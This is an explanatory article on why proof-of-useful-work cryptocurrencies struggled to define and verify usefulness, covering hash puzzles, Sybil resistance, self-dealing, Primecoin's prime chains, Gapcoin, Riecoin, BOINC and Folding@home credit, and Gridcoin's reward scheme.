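# Why proof-of-useful-work schemes struggled to define and verify usefulness

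## What a proof of work does, and what making it useful would require

A proof of work is easily checked evidence that a computer has done a required amount of computation. In 1993, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it as a defence against junk email. Senders would have to solve a small puzzle for every message, which would still let them write to friends but would take too much computation for them to write to ten million strangers. The best-known use today is Bitcoin, a digital currency in which thousands of computers that have no reason to trust one another keep a single shared record of payments. Proof of work determines which of them may add the next batch of payments, called a block, to the record.

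The computation that Bitcoin requires has no other use, and Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, calls it "intentionally useless". Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems*, put Bitcoin's electricity consumption in May 2020 at about 58 terawatt-hours a year, comparable to that of Bangladesh. A proof of useful work is a proof of work whose computation also benefits someone outside the network. Since 2013 designers have tried to build one from prime numbers, volunteer science, rented computing, the training and running of AI models, and matrix multiplication. Each of them had to define "benefit" in a form that a machine could check with little computation, which turned out to be much harder than finding computation that somebody wants.

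### Votes in a network where names are free

Bitcoin has no central register of members. Anyone can join, leave and come back under another name, since a name is only a cryptographic key, which a laptop can generate in a moment. Because one person can hold many names, Bitcoin can't settle disagreements by giving each name one vote. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can practically always pose as many, and this is now usually called a Sybil attack. Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not help, because an attacker with enough false members can use them to vouch for any number of others.

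Because an attacker cannot make up hardware, Douceur considered sending every newcomer a random number and requiring the solution to a computationally demanding puzzle within a time limit. This works badly as a way of telling people apart. Somebody with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest member can pass the test under a hundred names. And unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, an attacker can use one machine to pass it repeatedly, under as many names as they like.

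Bitcoin avoids the problem by counting computing power instead of people. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the currency, Nakamoto rejected one vote per internet address because anyone able to obtain many addresses could subvert it, and described proof of work as "essentially one-CPU-one-vote". Workers called miners earn rewards by adding blocks, and a miner with a tenth of the network's computing power adds about a tenth of the blocks, whether under one name or a thousand. A miner's chance of adding a block has to be roughly proportional to its computing power. Merlina, Garrett and Vitenberg (2024), in *On Replacing Cryptopuzzles with Useful Computation in Blockchain Proof-of-Work Protocols*, point out that if the chance grew faster than computing power, miners would gain by merging, and if it grew more slowly, they would gain by splitting up.

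The winner of each block collects newly created coins and the fees on the payments inside it. Each block also contains a fingerprint of the one before. This keeps the record safe by making it expensive to forge, because an attacker who wants to rewrite an old payment must redo the work for that block and every later one, and then overtake everybody else.

Gupta and colleagues call this kind of thing resource burning, and they note that a burned resource need not be wasted. Their example is reCAPTCHA, a test in which website visitors proved that they were human by typing out scanned words that software had failed to read. Visitors transcribed hundreds of millions of words from old books this way. It was in effect a proof of useful work, with human effort as the resource. But unlike an open currency network, reCAPTCHA had an operator who chose the words, so no visitor could submit a word of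 their own and collect a reward for reading it.

### The hash puzzle in numbers

A hash function turns any input into a string of bits of fixed length, which is 256 bits in Bitcoin. The same input always gives the same output, but even a slight change to the input gives an output that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a better way to get a particular kind of output than trying one input after another. A Bitcoin miner takes the block it wants to add, attaches an arbitrary number (the nonce) and computes the hash. If the result begins with enough zeros, the miner wins the right to add the block. If it doesn't, the miner changes the nonce and tries again.

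Say the rule demands k zero bits at the start. Each bit comes out as zero half the time, so a single try succeeds with probability 1/2^k, and the average search takes 2^k tries. With k = 20 that makes 1,048,576 tries, or about a second for a computer that manages a million hashes a second. With k = 40 it makes about 1.1 trillion, and the same computer needs nearly thirteen days. Checking takes one hash in both cases: the verifier computes the hash of the block and nonce once and looks at the zeros. Every extra zero doubles the cost of finding a solution and adds nothing to the cost of checking it. (Bitcoin's actual rule is that the hash must fall below a target number, which allows finer steps than doubling.)

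The figure 2^k is only an average. A miner who makes exactly 2^k tries has about a 63% chance of finding a solution. A miner who has already failed a million times at k = 20 can expect to need another 1,048,576 tries, the same as a miner who has just started.

### What the puzzle gives for nothing

Nobody cares what the answer to a hash puzzle is, so a designer can pick the puzzle purely for convenience. Merlina and colleagues examined what happens to each of these conveniences when the answer has to matter to someone, and much of their analysis describes what is lost.

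A proof-of-work network needs to be able to adjust the difficulty of its puzzles. Bitcoin aims for an average of one block every ten minutes. When more miners join, blocks come faster, and about every two weeks the software adjusts a single number, the target, to bring the average back. A customer's problem cannot be adjusted this way without changing the problem itself. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Adding cities makes it harder and removing them makes it easier, but either change means the miner answers a question the customer did not ask. Real jobs can also run out, unlike hash puzzles. If new jobs reach the network inside blocks, and making a block requires a job, then a network that runs out of jobs can never make another block.

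Checking also becomes harder, which matters because every full participant in the network checks every block. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed round trip, but confirming that no shorter one exists is typically as hard as finding the shortest one. A designer can make checking easy again by accepting any route shorter than some length L, but then someone has to choose L. If L is too long, the puzzle is trivial, and if it is too short, there may be no solution. With machine learning, a verifier may also have to fetch gigabytes or terabytes of data before it can check anything.

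A hash puzzle is also new for every block. Its input includes the fingerprint of the previous block and a fingerprint of the payments in the new one, including the miner's own reward. Someone who copies the winning nonce and substitutes their own name changes the input, so the hash no longer has the required zeros. Miners also can't stockpile solutions, because the next puzzle depends on a block that does not exist yet. A customer who wants something computed has no interest in these properties. If the designer mixes the block's data into the job, the answer may no longer be the one the customer wanted. If the designer leaves the data out, a miner can reuse an old solution or steal someone else's. Simple constructions cannot avoid this trade-off, though Merlina and colleagues think more sophisticated ones can.

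In a hash puzzle, failed attempts do not make the next attempt more likely to succeed. The textbook *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies*, by Narayanan and colleagues (2016), calls this property progress-freeness and explains it with a counterexample, a puzzle that takes exactly n steps. The fastest miner would always finish first, and the others would soon have no reason to take part. If one of two miners is 10% faster, that miner wins every reward with the n-step puzzle but about 52% of them with a hash puzzle.

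Ordinary matrix multiplication is a fixed-length job of this kind. It has a second drawback, which Merlina and colleagues describe. Suppose a miner is nine-tenths of the way through a multiplication when a rival's block arrives. The protocol requires the miner to accept the block and start a new job, but finishing the old one and hoping to win the dispute may pay better. If many miners do this, the record keeps splitting into competing versions. A hash miner doesn't have this incentive, because it loses nothing by switching. Progress can also carry over from one job to the next, so a miner who has stored a half-trained model has a head start on training a similar one.

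The last convenience is that a Bitcoin miner gains nothing from being free to choose much of the puzzle's input, for instance by reordering the payments, because no one can tell beforehand which inputs will produce a winning hash. Real problems, however, come in easy and hard versions that people can tell apart. The shortest trip through a set of cities is easy to find if the cities lie on a circle, for example, because it follows the circle. A network can refuse circles, but it cannot list every easy case. Worse, a customer can solve a problem before submitting it and pass the answer to a friend who mines. The friend wins the block at once and the two split the reward. Charging customers a fee does not prevent this if the fee goes to the winning miner, because the pair then get it back.

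### Three things a receipt might show

Even if a designer solves all of these problems and the network pays out for every valid receipt for useful work, it is still unclear what the receipt is evidence of. *Proof of Demand Is Not Proof of Work* (Demirel, 2026) separates three properties that are easy to confuse, namely work soundness, job binding and demand exogeneity (outside demand).

A small job makes the difference visible. A bakery has two shops. The first will bake 2 loaves and 1 cake, and the second will bake 3 cakes. A loaf takes 4 units of flour and 1 of butter, and a cake takes 2 of flour and 5 of butter. To find out what each shop needs, the bakery multiplies two matrices:

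A = [2 1; 0 3], B = [4 1; 2 5], A × B = [10 7; 6 15]

(Semicolons separate the rows.) The first shop needs 10 units of flour and 7 of butter, and the second needs 6 and 15. Calculating these amounts takes eight multiplications of single numbers. For matrices with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, the same method takes a billion. If the matrices are large enough, the bakery would rather pay a stranger to do the calculation.

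Work soundness means an accepted receipt shows that someone did the required computation. Job binding means the receipt shows that the computation was the particular job requested, here A times B. Outside demand means the request came from someone independent of the worker.

Suppose a worker ignores the bakery's matrices, fills two matrices of the same size with random numbers, multiplies them correctly and presents a receipt. Work soundness holds, because the network required eight multiplications and the worker performed eight. A network that pays for work soundness alone would therefore pay this worker in full. But job binding fails, because the bakery's matrices have not been multiplied, and outside demand fails, because nobody wanted the product of the random numbers.

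This case occurs in practice. In *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, Komargodski and Weinstein deliberately work in a setting where "the miner itself chooses the input". Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, found that Pearl, a live currency built on Komargodski and Weinstein's method, accepts random matrices because its verification does not check where they came from.

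The natural fix is to put orders on record. The bakery publishes a fingerprint of A and B along with its fee, and the network accepts only a receipt for the product of those two matrices. This stops the worker with the random numbers until he opens a second account under another name. He uses it to order the product of two random matrices, pays the fee, fills the order, and gets the fee back along with the network's reward. In this self-dealing, the computation took place and matched the order, but there was no outside demand for it. A verifier cannot tell this receipt from one for the bakery's order, since both show an unknown name paying another unknown name for a multiplication. Demirel writes that a certified computation "need not be anyone's demanded job", and he proves that when pseudonyms are free, the network's own receipts cannot close this gap.

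Work soundness can also fail when the answer is correct and useful. If the bakery sends in the same order as last week, the worker can return last week's answer from a file. The bakery still gets correct numbers for a real order, but the worker has skipped the computation that the currency's safety depends on. Customers want to pay as little as possible for answers, while the network needs each block to take a lot of computation, so these aims conflict to some extent from the start.

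One way to reduce the strain is to stop taking problems from customers. Merlina and colleagues call a task strongly useful if someone outside the network wants the solution to one specific instance, as the bakery does, and weakly useful if someone wants solutions to any instances of a certain class. Their example of a weakly useful task is solving travelling salesman problems for a scientist who wants a large collection of them and does not mind which ones. For weakly useful tasks, the network can generate fresh instances for each block itself, much as it does with hashes, so no one can forge an order. But the designer has to find a class of problems whose solutions are worth having even when no one chose the instances.

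## Primecoin, 2013: prime number chains that a machine can check

Primecoin, which a developer using the name Sunny King released on 7 July 2013, was the first currency to try a class of this kind. Its miners search for chains of prime numbers in which each prime is almost exactly double the one before. In *Primecoin*, King (2013) presented it as the first cryptocurrency on the market with a proof of work other than hashing, and expected the chains to have "additional potential scientific value".

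### Chains of nearly doubled primes

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. People who hunt for record primes mostly look for single enormous ones, which would make a poor puzzle because they take too long to check. King needed something hard to find but made of numbers small enough to test quickly. Chains of primes met both requirements because, with the methods King knew of, each additional prime made a chain many times harder to find, while the primes themselves could stay at around a hundred digits.

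Primecoin accepts three types of chain. In a Cunningham chain of the first kind, each prime is one more than twice the previous one, as in 41, 83, 167. In a Cunningham chain of the second kind, each is one less than twice the previous one, as in 19, 37, 73. A bi-twin chain consists of twin primes, which are pairs that differ by 2, and the midpoint of each pair is double the midpoint of the pair before. The numbers 5, 7, 11 and 13 form a bi-twin chain with midpoints 6 and 12. Its lower members, 5 and 11, are a Cunningham chain of the first kind, and its upper members, 7 and 13, are one of the second kind. (King counts this as a chain of four primes. The mathematician Cook (2026), in *Bi-twin prime chains*, counts pairs and gives it a length of two.)

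King calls the first midpoint the origin of the chain. A single Cunningham chain also has an origin, where the midpoint would be if the chain had its other half. For a chain of the first kind, the origin is one more than the first prime, so the chain 89, 179, 359, 719, 1439, 2879 has origin 90. Doubling the origin repeatedly gives 180, 360, 720, 1440 and 2880, and subtracting 1 from each gives the rest of the chain. The next number would be 5759, which is 13 × 443, so the chain ends after six primes.

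### Tying the chain to the block

A Primecoin miner assembles a block and hashes its header, a short summary that includes a fingerprint of the payments. The network accepts a chain only if its origin is a multiple of that hash, read as a number. If the hash is 15, for example, the chain that starts at 89 qualifies because its origin, 90, is 6 × 15. The miner publishes the block along with the quotient, 6, which King calls the certificate. A real hash has 256 bits, or about 78 decimal digits. Miners usually fix the hash, use a sieve to cross out multiples that would give a chain containing a number with a small factor, and test the rest.

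The verifier starts from the hash and the certificate. It multiplies 15 by 6, subtracts 1 and gets 89. It then checks whether 89 is prime with the Fermat test, which raises 2 to the power n − 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by n. The remainder is always 1 if n is an odd prime. For n = 89, 2^11 is 2048, which is 23 × 89 + 1, so 2^11 leaves remainder 1, and so does its eighth power, 2^88.

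For the later numbers in the chain, the verifier uses a related method, the Euler-Lagrange-Lifchitz test, which relies on the previous number, p, having passed. To test q = 2p + 1, it divides 2^p by q and checks the remainder. According to Cook's *Primecoin primality test*, 2^p should be one less than a multiple of q if p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and one more than a multiple of q if p leaves remainder 3. Since 89 leaves remainder 1, 2^89 should be one less than a multiple of 179, and it is. The verifier continues up to 2879 and stops when 5759 fails.

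A few composite numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), also pass the Fermat test. King accepted this because such numbers are very rare compared with primes, and a strict proof of primality would have slowed every verifier down. Cook points out that the network accepts numbers that pass the software's test, whether or not they are really prime. So even here, where the benefit has an exact mathematical definition, the network pays miners for meeting a slightly different standard, although the difference hardly ever matters for numbers of this size.

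The rule about the origin gives Primecoin the same protection against theft and stockpiling as a hash puzzle. If a thief copies the certificate 6 into another block, whose hash is 17, the origin becomes 102, and the chain ends after one prime, because 101 is prime but 203 is 7 × 29. Storing a large number of known chains does not help a miner either, since practically none of their origins will be multiples of a new 78-digit hash. King also set a lower bound on the hash, because otherwise a miner could look for a block with a very small hash. In the extreme case, a hash of 1 would divide every origin. Each block's fingerprint, which the next block has to include, covers the certificate as well as the header, so a miner cannot prepare one certificate for several blocks in a row.

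### Fractions of a prime

Chain length alone is too coarse a measure for adjusting the difficulty. Bitcoin Magazine's *Primecoin*, published at the launch, suggested that a chain of eight primes might be a hundred times harder to find than a chain of seven. King first thought of requiring larger primes instead, but that would have slowed down verification, and the difficulty would not have risen evenly. His solution was to use the number at which the chain fails. If a chain has k primes, the next number is p, and the Fermat test of p leaves remainder r, then the length of the chain is

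d = k + (p − r)/p

In the example, 2^5758 leaves remainder 2324 when divided by 5759. The length is therefore 6 + 3435/5759, or about 6.60. The chain would meet a network requirement of 6.5 but not 6.7.

The fraction has no mathematical significance. The number 5759 is composite whatever the remainder is, and a chain of length 6.6 is no closer to having a seventh prime than one of length 6.1. The remainder in effect acts as a random number that decides which chains qualify. If remainders are spread evenly, a required length of 6.6 excludes 60% of chains with exactly six primes. The excluded chains would interest a mathematician just as much as the others, but they earn nothing and are never recorded.

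This substitute for the hash target also made the currency a little less secure. King acknowledged that the remainders are not spread quite evenly, and that the step from one whole length to the next depends on an estimate of how much harder the longer chain is to find. He wrote that an attacker who manipulated the difficulty might be able to take over the record with somewhat less than half of the network's computing power. *A Survey on Consensus Mechanisms and Mining Strategy Management in Blockchain Networks* (2018) also objects that Primecoin's puzzle does not reproduce the random draw that is supposed to determine who adds the next block.

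### Rented machines and record chains

Two weeks after the launch, programmers were still working on Primecoin software for graphics cards, so people could compete using ordinary processors, which anyone could rent. Somebody posted instructions on a Bitcoin forum for renting them, with a discount code for the cloud company DigitalOcean. The code earned its owner $10 for every new customer who spent at least $10. More than 18,000 people signed up, according to CoinDesk's *Discount code and Primecoin mining enthusiasm cause cloud server overload*. DigitalOcean grew as much in two days as it normally did in 90, and temporarily stopped customers from creating servers in Amsterdam and New York.

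King reported on Primecoin's progress in a series of forum posts that began with *Weekly Update #45* (2013). At its peak on the first full weekend, the network had about 1,000 times the mining power of its first day, partly because miners had improved the software. The required chain length rose from 7 at launch to almost 10 by mid-November. King estimated that length 10 took over ten thousand times as much computation as length 7, or more than twenty times as much for each extra prime on average.

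The miners broke several world records in the first week. They found a chain of 12 primes in July and one of 13 in September. Finance Magnates' *Primecoin turns one year old* reported that by the currency's first anniversary they held 5 of the 21 world records for simultaneous primes, a category that includes patterns other than chains. King told the community that when he designed Primecoin, he had doubted it would break any record. In October 2026 Primecoin still held six records for the largest known Cunningham chains, all for lengths between 11 and 14.

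Miners earned nothing extra for finding longer chains than the network required. Bitcoin Magazine gives the block reward as 999 divided by the square of the difficulty, which is the chain length required at the time. The reward was therefore about 20 coins at length 7 and 10 coins at length 10. A miner who found a chain of 13 primes when 10 were enough received the same reward as one who found 10. Miners found the long chains by luck, during a very large number of searches for shorter ones.

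Primecoin's price peaked at $7.58 on 29 November 2013, according to CoinMarketCap's *Primecoin price*. By 12 May 2026 it had fallen to about 3.6 cents. CryptoSlate put the value of all Primecoins that day at $2.1 million and the past day's trading at $327. The network was still running in 2026, though Cook's *Prime chains* notes that its market value was about a millionth of Bitcoin's.

*Challenges of Proof-of-Useful-Work (PoUW)* (2022) takes Primecoin's success as evidence that proof of useful work is viable. Its success is good evidence that a currency can run on prime chains for years, but it does not show that anyone wants the chains, since buyers pay for the coin and not for the mathematics, which is free to everyone.

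### Who wanted the chains

Many people asked King about the scientific value of the chains, and he answered in one of his July updates. Mathematicians believe that there are infinitely many chains of every length and that their frequency follows a law similar to the one for primes in general, but nobody at the time could prove this even for twin primes. King hoped that the network would supply experimental data and encourage better search algorithms, and that both might offer clues. Bitcoin Magazine made much the same case, noting that mathematicians first guessed the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes of a given size are, by looking at lists of primes.

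The precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because mathematicians have already made a conjecture about prime chains. *The Bateman-Horn Conjecture* (2018) describes a general formula that predicts how many chains of a given length to expect below any large number. The formula was still unproven, and no number of examples could prove it.

Primecoin's data are also poorly suited to testing the formula. A mathematician would need to know how many numbers the miners tried to measure how common chains are, but the blocks store only the successes. The successes are also not a random sample, because miners favour origins divisible by many small primes, which then cannot divide any number in the chain. In the forum thread *What is done with the found primes*, one user posted a record from July 2013 whose origin is a multiple of every prime up to 37.

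Someone who cared more about the primes than the money started the thread to ask where to find them. The answer was to install the Primecoin software, open its debugging console and type a command, and for several years there was no easier way. The website PRIMES.ZONE eventually collected 4,599,221 chains containing 47,334,011 primes. According to the site, more than two million chains, including two world records, had until then been inaccessible to mathematicians without a deep knowledge of blockchains.

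Outside the network, Jens Kruse Andersen, Dirk Augustin and Henri Lifchitz added Primecoin's discoveries to the tables of record primes and chains they maintained. But no known number theory paper draws on the collected chains. *Alternative Mining Puzzles*, a set of lecture slides from Texas A&M University, describes the benefit of useful puzzles up to about 2014 as "limited". *Ofelimos*, a paper by Fitzi, Kiayias and colleagues on a later protocol in which customers submit the problems, calls Primecoin's chains "mathematical objects of dubious usefulness". The evidence mostly supports that view, since the chains have some value as records but have not yielded the hoped-for clues about the distribution of primes.

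### No way to order a chain

King's rule contributes to this result because the block's hash determines where each miner has to search, so nobody can choose the location. By contrast, the number theorists Sorenson and Webster (2018), in *Two Algorithms to Find Primes in Patterns*, set out to find every instance of a given pattern up to a given limit. They found some new Cunningham chains of length 15, and every group of four primes of the form x, x + 2, x + 6, x + 8 up to 10^17. A complete list like this can show which chain is the smallest of its length, or how many there are below the limit. Primecoin's miners could not have produced such a list, because their hashes scatter them across a vast range of numbers and no one searches any part of it completely.

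The rule also keeps them away from smaller numbers, where long chains are easier to find because primes are more common. As of late 2026, the two longest known Cunningham chains have 20 primes each. John Armitage found both that year, and they start with numbers of 25 and 26 digits. A Primecoin origin has to be a multiple of a hash of about 78 digits, so no Primecoin block could have contained either chain.

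If King had let customers request chains in a particular range, they could have ordered chains they had already found. Fitzi and colleagues consider this the fundamental dilemma of the early designs, because a network that restricts its problems enough to prevent such orders may produce answers that are useful to no one.

Primecoin chose the restriction, which rules out self-dealing but also outside demand. Its chains are at best what Merlina and colleagues call weakly useful.

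### Gapcoin and Riecoin

A mathematician who wanted a different pattern of primes could still start another currency, and two soon appeared. Gapcoin, launched on 21 October 2014, pays miners for finding unusually long gaps between consecutive primes. Gaps are longer on average among large numbers, so the network measures each gap by its merit, the length of the gap divided by the natural logarithm of the prime before it. The average merit is about 1. After 89, for example, the next prime is 97, so the gap is 8 and its merit is 8/4.49, or about 1.8. To make mining harder, the network raises the minimum merit. Gapcoin ties the prime to the block slightly differently from Primecoin. Cook's *Prime gaps and Gapcoin* explains that the prime must have the form h × 2^a + b, where h is a block hash and b is smaller than 2^a. The prime therefore begins with the hash when written in binary, and the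 miner can choose only the digits after it.

In 2017 Gapcoin's miners found a prime gap of 8350 after an 87-digit prime, with a merit of 41.94. Nicely (2017), in *New prime gap of maximum known merit*, announced it as the first known gap with a merit above 40 and reported that a deterministic test had certified both ends as prime. *Analytic Number Theory and Algebraic Asymptotic Analysis* (2024) cites it as the record as of September 2022. By another common measure, which divides the gap by the square of the logarithm of the starting prime, it scores only 0.21, while a gap of 1132 that Bertil Nyman discovered in 1999 scores 0.92. Cook presumes that the miner needed only a much smaller gap and got lucky, as Primecoin's miners did with their longest chains.

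Riecoin miners look for clusters, which are groups of primes packed as closely as such groups generally can be. Three primes must span at least 6, as in 13, 17, 19, except among the very smallest primes. *Prime clusters and Riecoin* (Cook, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Riecoin was worth about a quarter as much as Primecoin, and Gapcoin about a tenth as much as Riecoin. Cook notes that the time needed to solve a puzzle should be roughly predictable, and that the Hardy-Littlewood conjectures make this possible for clusters by estimating how often they occur. The conjectures work well at the sizes Riecoin miners search, so the currency would be unaffected if they turned out to be false for extremely large numbers. The same predictability makes the results less useful to science, because further examples of a pattern are unlikely to teach mathematicians much when they can already estimate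 how often it occurs.

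## Coins for volunteer science: Folding@home, BOINC and Gridcoin

In volunteer computing, scientists split a computation into small tasks and send these to computers whose owners have offered spare processing time. Two early projects were SETI@home, which launched in 1999 and searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, and Folding@home, which launched in 2000 and simulates how proteins fold and move. Most later projects use BOINC, free software from the University of California, Berkeley. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019) counts about 30 projects with some 700,000 active devices, and notes that their results have led to many papers in Nature, Science and other leading journals.

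There is therefore little doubt that this work has the outside demand that Primecoin lacked. The harder problem is checking the results. Anyone can test a chain of primes in a moment, but checking a protein simulation usually means running it again.

For years, volunteers did this work unpaid. Anderson estimates that a petaflop of computing power (a million billion calculations a second) would cost $42 million a year to rent from Amazon, while a volunteer project of that size costs its scientists about $100,000. Volunteers pay for the computers and electricity, and get points on a public leaderboard in return. In 2013 a currency called Gridcoin began to pay coins for those points.

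### Credit that nobody could sell

A BOINC project gives volunteers credit for completed tasks. One credit, or Cobblestone, stands for 1/200 of a day's work by a reference processor that performs a billion floating-point operations (calculations with fractional numbers) a second. That is 432 billion operations. (Anderson's paper omits the factor of 200.) The average volunteer's processor performs 16.5 billion operations a second, so it could earn about 3,300 credits in a day of uninterrupted work.

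If all of a project's tasks are alike, the scientists can time one on a known computer and award the same credit for each. Otherwise BOINC first estimates the credit by multiplying the running time by the peak speed of the processors used. This overstates the work, because no program keeps a processor fully busy, and graphics cards usually fall furthest short of their peak. The server therefore scales the estimates down to match the most efficient version of the program, and also adjusts for differences between computers that run the same version. Finally, it averages the estimates for all the computers that did the same task, giving less weight to outliers, and awards each computer that average.

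Volunteers use credit to track their progress and to compete, alone or in teams, and projects use it to measure their computing capacity. Anderson, who led BOINC's development, adds that credit "can serve as proof-of-work for virtual currency systems". But credit measures the amount of computation in a task, not how much the result matters.

### The same task on two computers

BOINC's designers assumed that some volunteers would send back wrong answers, through faulty hardware or on purpose. According to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), the basic principle is that everything except the project's own servers is unreliable, "even maliciously so".

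The standard defence is to send each task to two unrelated computers. If their answers agree, the server accepts the result and grants credit. If not, it sends out a third copy, and keeps sending copies until enough answers agree or it reaches a limit. The required number of matching answers is the quorum. Einstein@Home, which looks for pulsars in data from radio telescopes, used a quorum of three in its first year and has used two since. The matching answers have to come from different volunteers.

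A cheater can get around the last condition by registering each computer under a different name, but that only helps if both copies of a task go to the cheater's machines. Suppose someone controls 1% of a project's computers and invents all their answers. If the server assigns copies at random, the second copy will go to another of those computers only about 1% of the time. Otherwise, the invented answer will conflict with an honest one, and a third computer will break the tie.

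Checking whether two answers agree is not always straightforward, because processors round numbers differently and two computers can run the same task correctly but return slightly different results. For many programs, the scientists can set a tolerance for these differences. In physical simulations, though, a tiny difference at the start can grow until the final results look unrelated. For these simulations, BOINC sends all copies of a task to computers of the same type, which should produce identical results.

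Matching results are also weak evidence of honest work when nearly every task has the same answer. Most large numbers that a project tests for primality are composite, so a cheater could answer "not prime" every time and usually match an honest volunteer testing the same number. Anderson proposes having the program also return an extra value that depends on its intermediate calculations. Prime-hunting projects use the remainder at the end of the test, called a residue, which a cheater cannot guess.

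Running everything twice halves a project's capacity. BOINC can reduce this overhead by counting how many results in a row from each computer have passed the comparison. Once the count passes a threshold, the server double-checks only some of that computer's tasks, and fewer as the count rises. Anderson writes that this brings the overhead close to zero while keeping the error rate low, even when some volunteers are malicious.

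### Folding@home's bonus for speed

Folding@home has its own software and points. Its staff run a task from each research project on a benchmark machine and set the task's base points in proportion to the time it takes. An older Folding@home page, *How do you decide how much credit a work unit is worth?*, describes the machine as a Linux computer with an Intel Core i5 processor. The staff also used it to set points for graphics card tasks, so that volunteers would get "equal pay for equal work" whatever hardware they had.

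In 2010 Folding@home added a bonus for fast return. Many of its projects use one round of results to set up the next, so a result that arrives within a day is more useful than the same result a week later. Folding@home's *Points, stats & passkey* gives the formula as

points = base points × max(1, √(k × deadline ÷ time taken))

The deadline and the time taken are in days, and k is normally 0.75. The "max" ensures that a volunteer who returns a task before the deadline gets at least the base points.

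A task worth 1,000 base points might keep the benchmark machine busy for eight hours, or a third of a day. The standard deadline is 30 times the benchmark time plus two days, or 12 days, so k times the deadline is 9. A volunteer who returns the task after one day gets √9 = 3 times the base, or 3,000 points. After four days the factor is √2.25 = 1.5, which gives 1,500 points. After about 8.7 days the server reassigns the task, and the original volunteer can then earn only the base points, or nothing after 12 days.

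A computer that is four times as fast therefore earns twice as many points per task and eight times as many per day. Folding@home can use this rule because its points don't give anyone control over anything, but Bitcoin could not award blocks this way, because a miner's chance of winning has to be roughly proportional to computing power.

To qualify for the bonus, a volunteer must have returned at least ten eligible tasks and at least 80% of all tasks assigned. They also need a passkey, which Folding@home sends by email. Two volunteers can choose the same username, and without passkeys the project cannot tell them apart, so if one cheats, both lose points.

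Folding@home says its points should reflect scientific gain because donors choose their hardware and software to maximise them. Its staff can raise the factor k for more valuable research. Folding@home's points therefore include a scientist's judgement of what the work is worth, which BOINC's standard credit does not.

### Faked results for unpaid credit

People cheated even when credit had no cash value. At the end of February 2013, PrimeGrid, a BOINC project that searches for large primes, discovered that a small group of participants had been faking results. RaymondFO reproduced PrimeGrid's announcement from that April in *The PrimeGrid Cheating Scandal*, a thread on the forum of World Community Grid, another BOINC project. The cheaters had faked sieving tasks, in which a computer looks for factors of candidate numbers to rule some out before full primality tests. PrimeGrid changed its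 validation software and took the credit back from the cheaters and their teams, some of which lost more than a billion credits.

Eight of the accounts also had credit at World Community Grid, where they had all registered on 19 or 20 January. A technician there found that none of their results had passed validation. World Community Grid nevertheless tightened its limits on daily tasks and on credit for invalid results.

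### From recent credit to coins

Gridcoin's developers launched it in 2013 as a modified copy of Litecoin, another digital currency, and replaced it with a heavily revised version in 2015. *Breaking and Fixing Gridcoin* (Grothe, Niemann and colleagues, 2017) describes how the revised version worked.

Gridcoin pays according to recent average credit, which BOINC projects publish for every volunteer. This is a running average of daily credit in which the weight of past work halves every week. A volunteer who starts earning a steady 3,300 credits a day has an average of 1,650 after one week and 2,475 after two. If they stop, the average halves each week.

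Gridcoin turns this into a magnitude for each project on its list of approved projects:

magnitude = participant's average ÷ (Gridcoin team's average × number of approved projects)

The denominator includes the Gridcoin team's total for that project, and participants originally had to join the team to earn anything. The sum of a participant's magnitudes determines their share of the research rewards, which the software keeps at about 50,000 coins per 1,000 blocks.

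Suppose there are 20 approved projects, and a participant has an average of 3,300 on one where the whole team has 330,000. The participant accounts for 1% of the team's work on one of 20 projects, or 0.05% of the total, and earns about 25 coins per 1,000 blocks.

The formula in effect gives every project an equal budget. A project therefore cannot attract more coins by awarding more credit, because giving everyone ten times as much would leave their shares unchanged. But the reward for the same computation depends on how many others have chosen the same project. If our participant moved to a project where the team's total was only 33,000, including their own credit, the reward would rise to 250 coins. If everyone chose projects only for the reward, each project would end up with about the same amount of computing, regardless of how much its scientists needed.

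Participants compared the rates that projects paid. *gridcoin weekly project update 20 nov 17* (2017) listed what each project paid, in coins and dollars, per 1,000 of average credit. At the rates for 30 October, a computer with an average credit of 4,700 on NFS@Home would have earned $1.36 a day. One reader commented that he ran some projects "for pure profit", but also liked a PrimeGrid search that paid badly.

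### Admitting projects and collecting their statistics

BOINC is free software, and anyone can set up a server. Without a list of approved projects, a participant could start their own project, award themselves enormous amounts of credit and collect coins for it. Gridcoin prevents this by letting its users vote on which projects to admit. Under the procedure in *gridcoin whitelist process proposal*, users vote in a two-week poll inside the Gridcoin software, with votes weighted by both magnitude and coin balance. If the vote passes, the project's administrator must still confirm that the project is ready for the extra volunteers. Gridcoin can also suspend a project temporarily, which its users call greylisting.

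Gridcoin then has to transfer the credit figures from the projects to its blockchain. In the version that Grothe and colleagues studied, a participant who added a block wrote their own average credit into it. The other participants' software checked that figure against a statistics website run by Gridcoin's administrators and rejected the block if the two differed. Whoever controlled the website could therefore change anyone's reward.

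To avoid relying on one website, many participants' computers later downloaded the statistics directly from the projects each day and compared them. This was harder to manipulate but put a heavy load on the servers. In *Member Poll*, a 2018 thread on PrimeGrid's forum, Goetz called it "a very effective DDOS attack", meaning that simultaneous requests overwhelmed the server. A Gridcoin contributor said in the thread that developers were testing a stopgap in which one computer, called a scraper, collected the statistics for everyone. He acknowledged that this meant trusting whoever ran it.

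### Coins, not science, protect the record

Gridcoin protects its record of payments with proof of stake, not with the scientific work. Under proof of stake, a participant's chance of adding the next block depends on how many coins they hold. Each batch of coins that has stayed in place for at least 16 hours gives its owner one hash attempt per second, and a larger batch makes each attempt more likely to succeed. A faster computer does not get more attempts, so the process uses very little electricity.

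In the version that Grothe and colleagues examined, recent BOINC work also made the target somewhat easier to hit. But people who did no BOINC work could still add blocks, for a much smaller reward. An attacker would have needed 51% of all the coins to take over the record.

BOINC tasks would be poorly suited to protecting Gridcoin's transaction record. They do not include the fingerprint of a block, some take weeks, and the results go to a project's server, where other Gridcoin users cannot check them. Strictly speaking, Gridcoin is therefore a proof-of-stake currency that gives extra coins to volunteers, not a proof of useful work. Its advantage over Bitcoin is that nearly all the electricity goes into the science.

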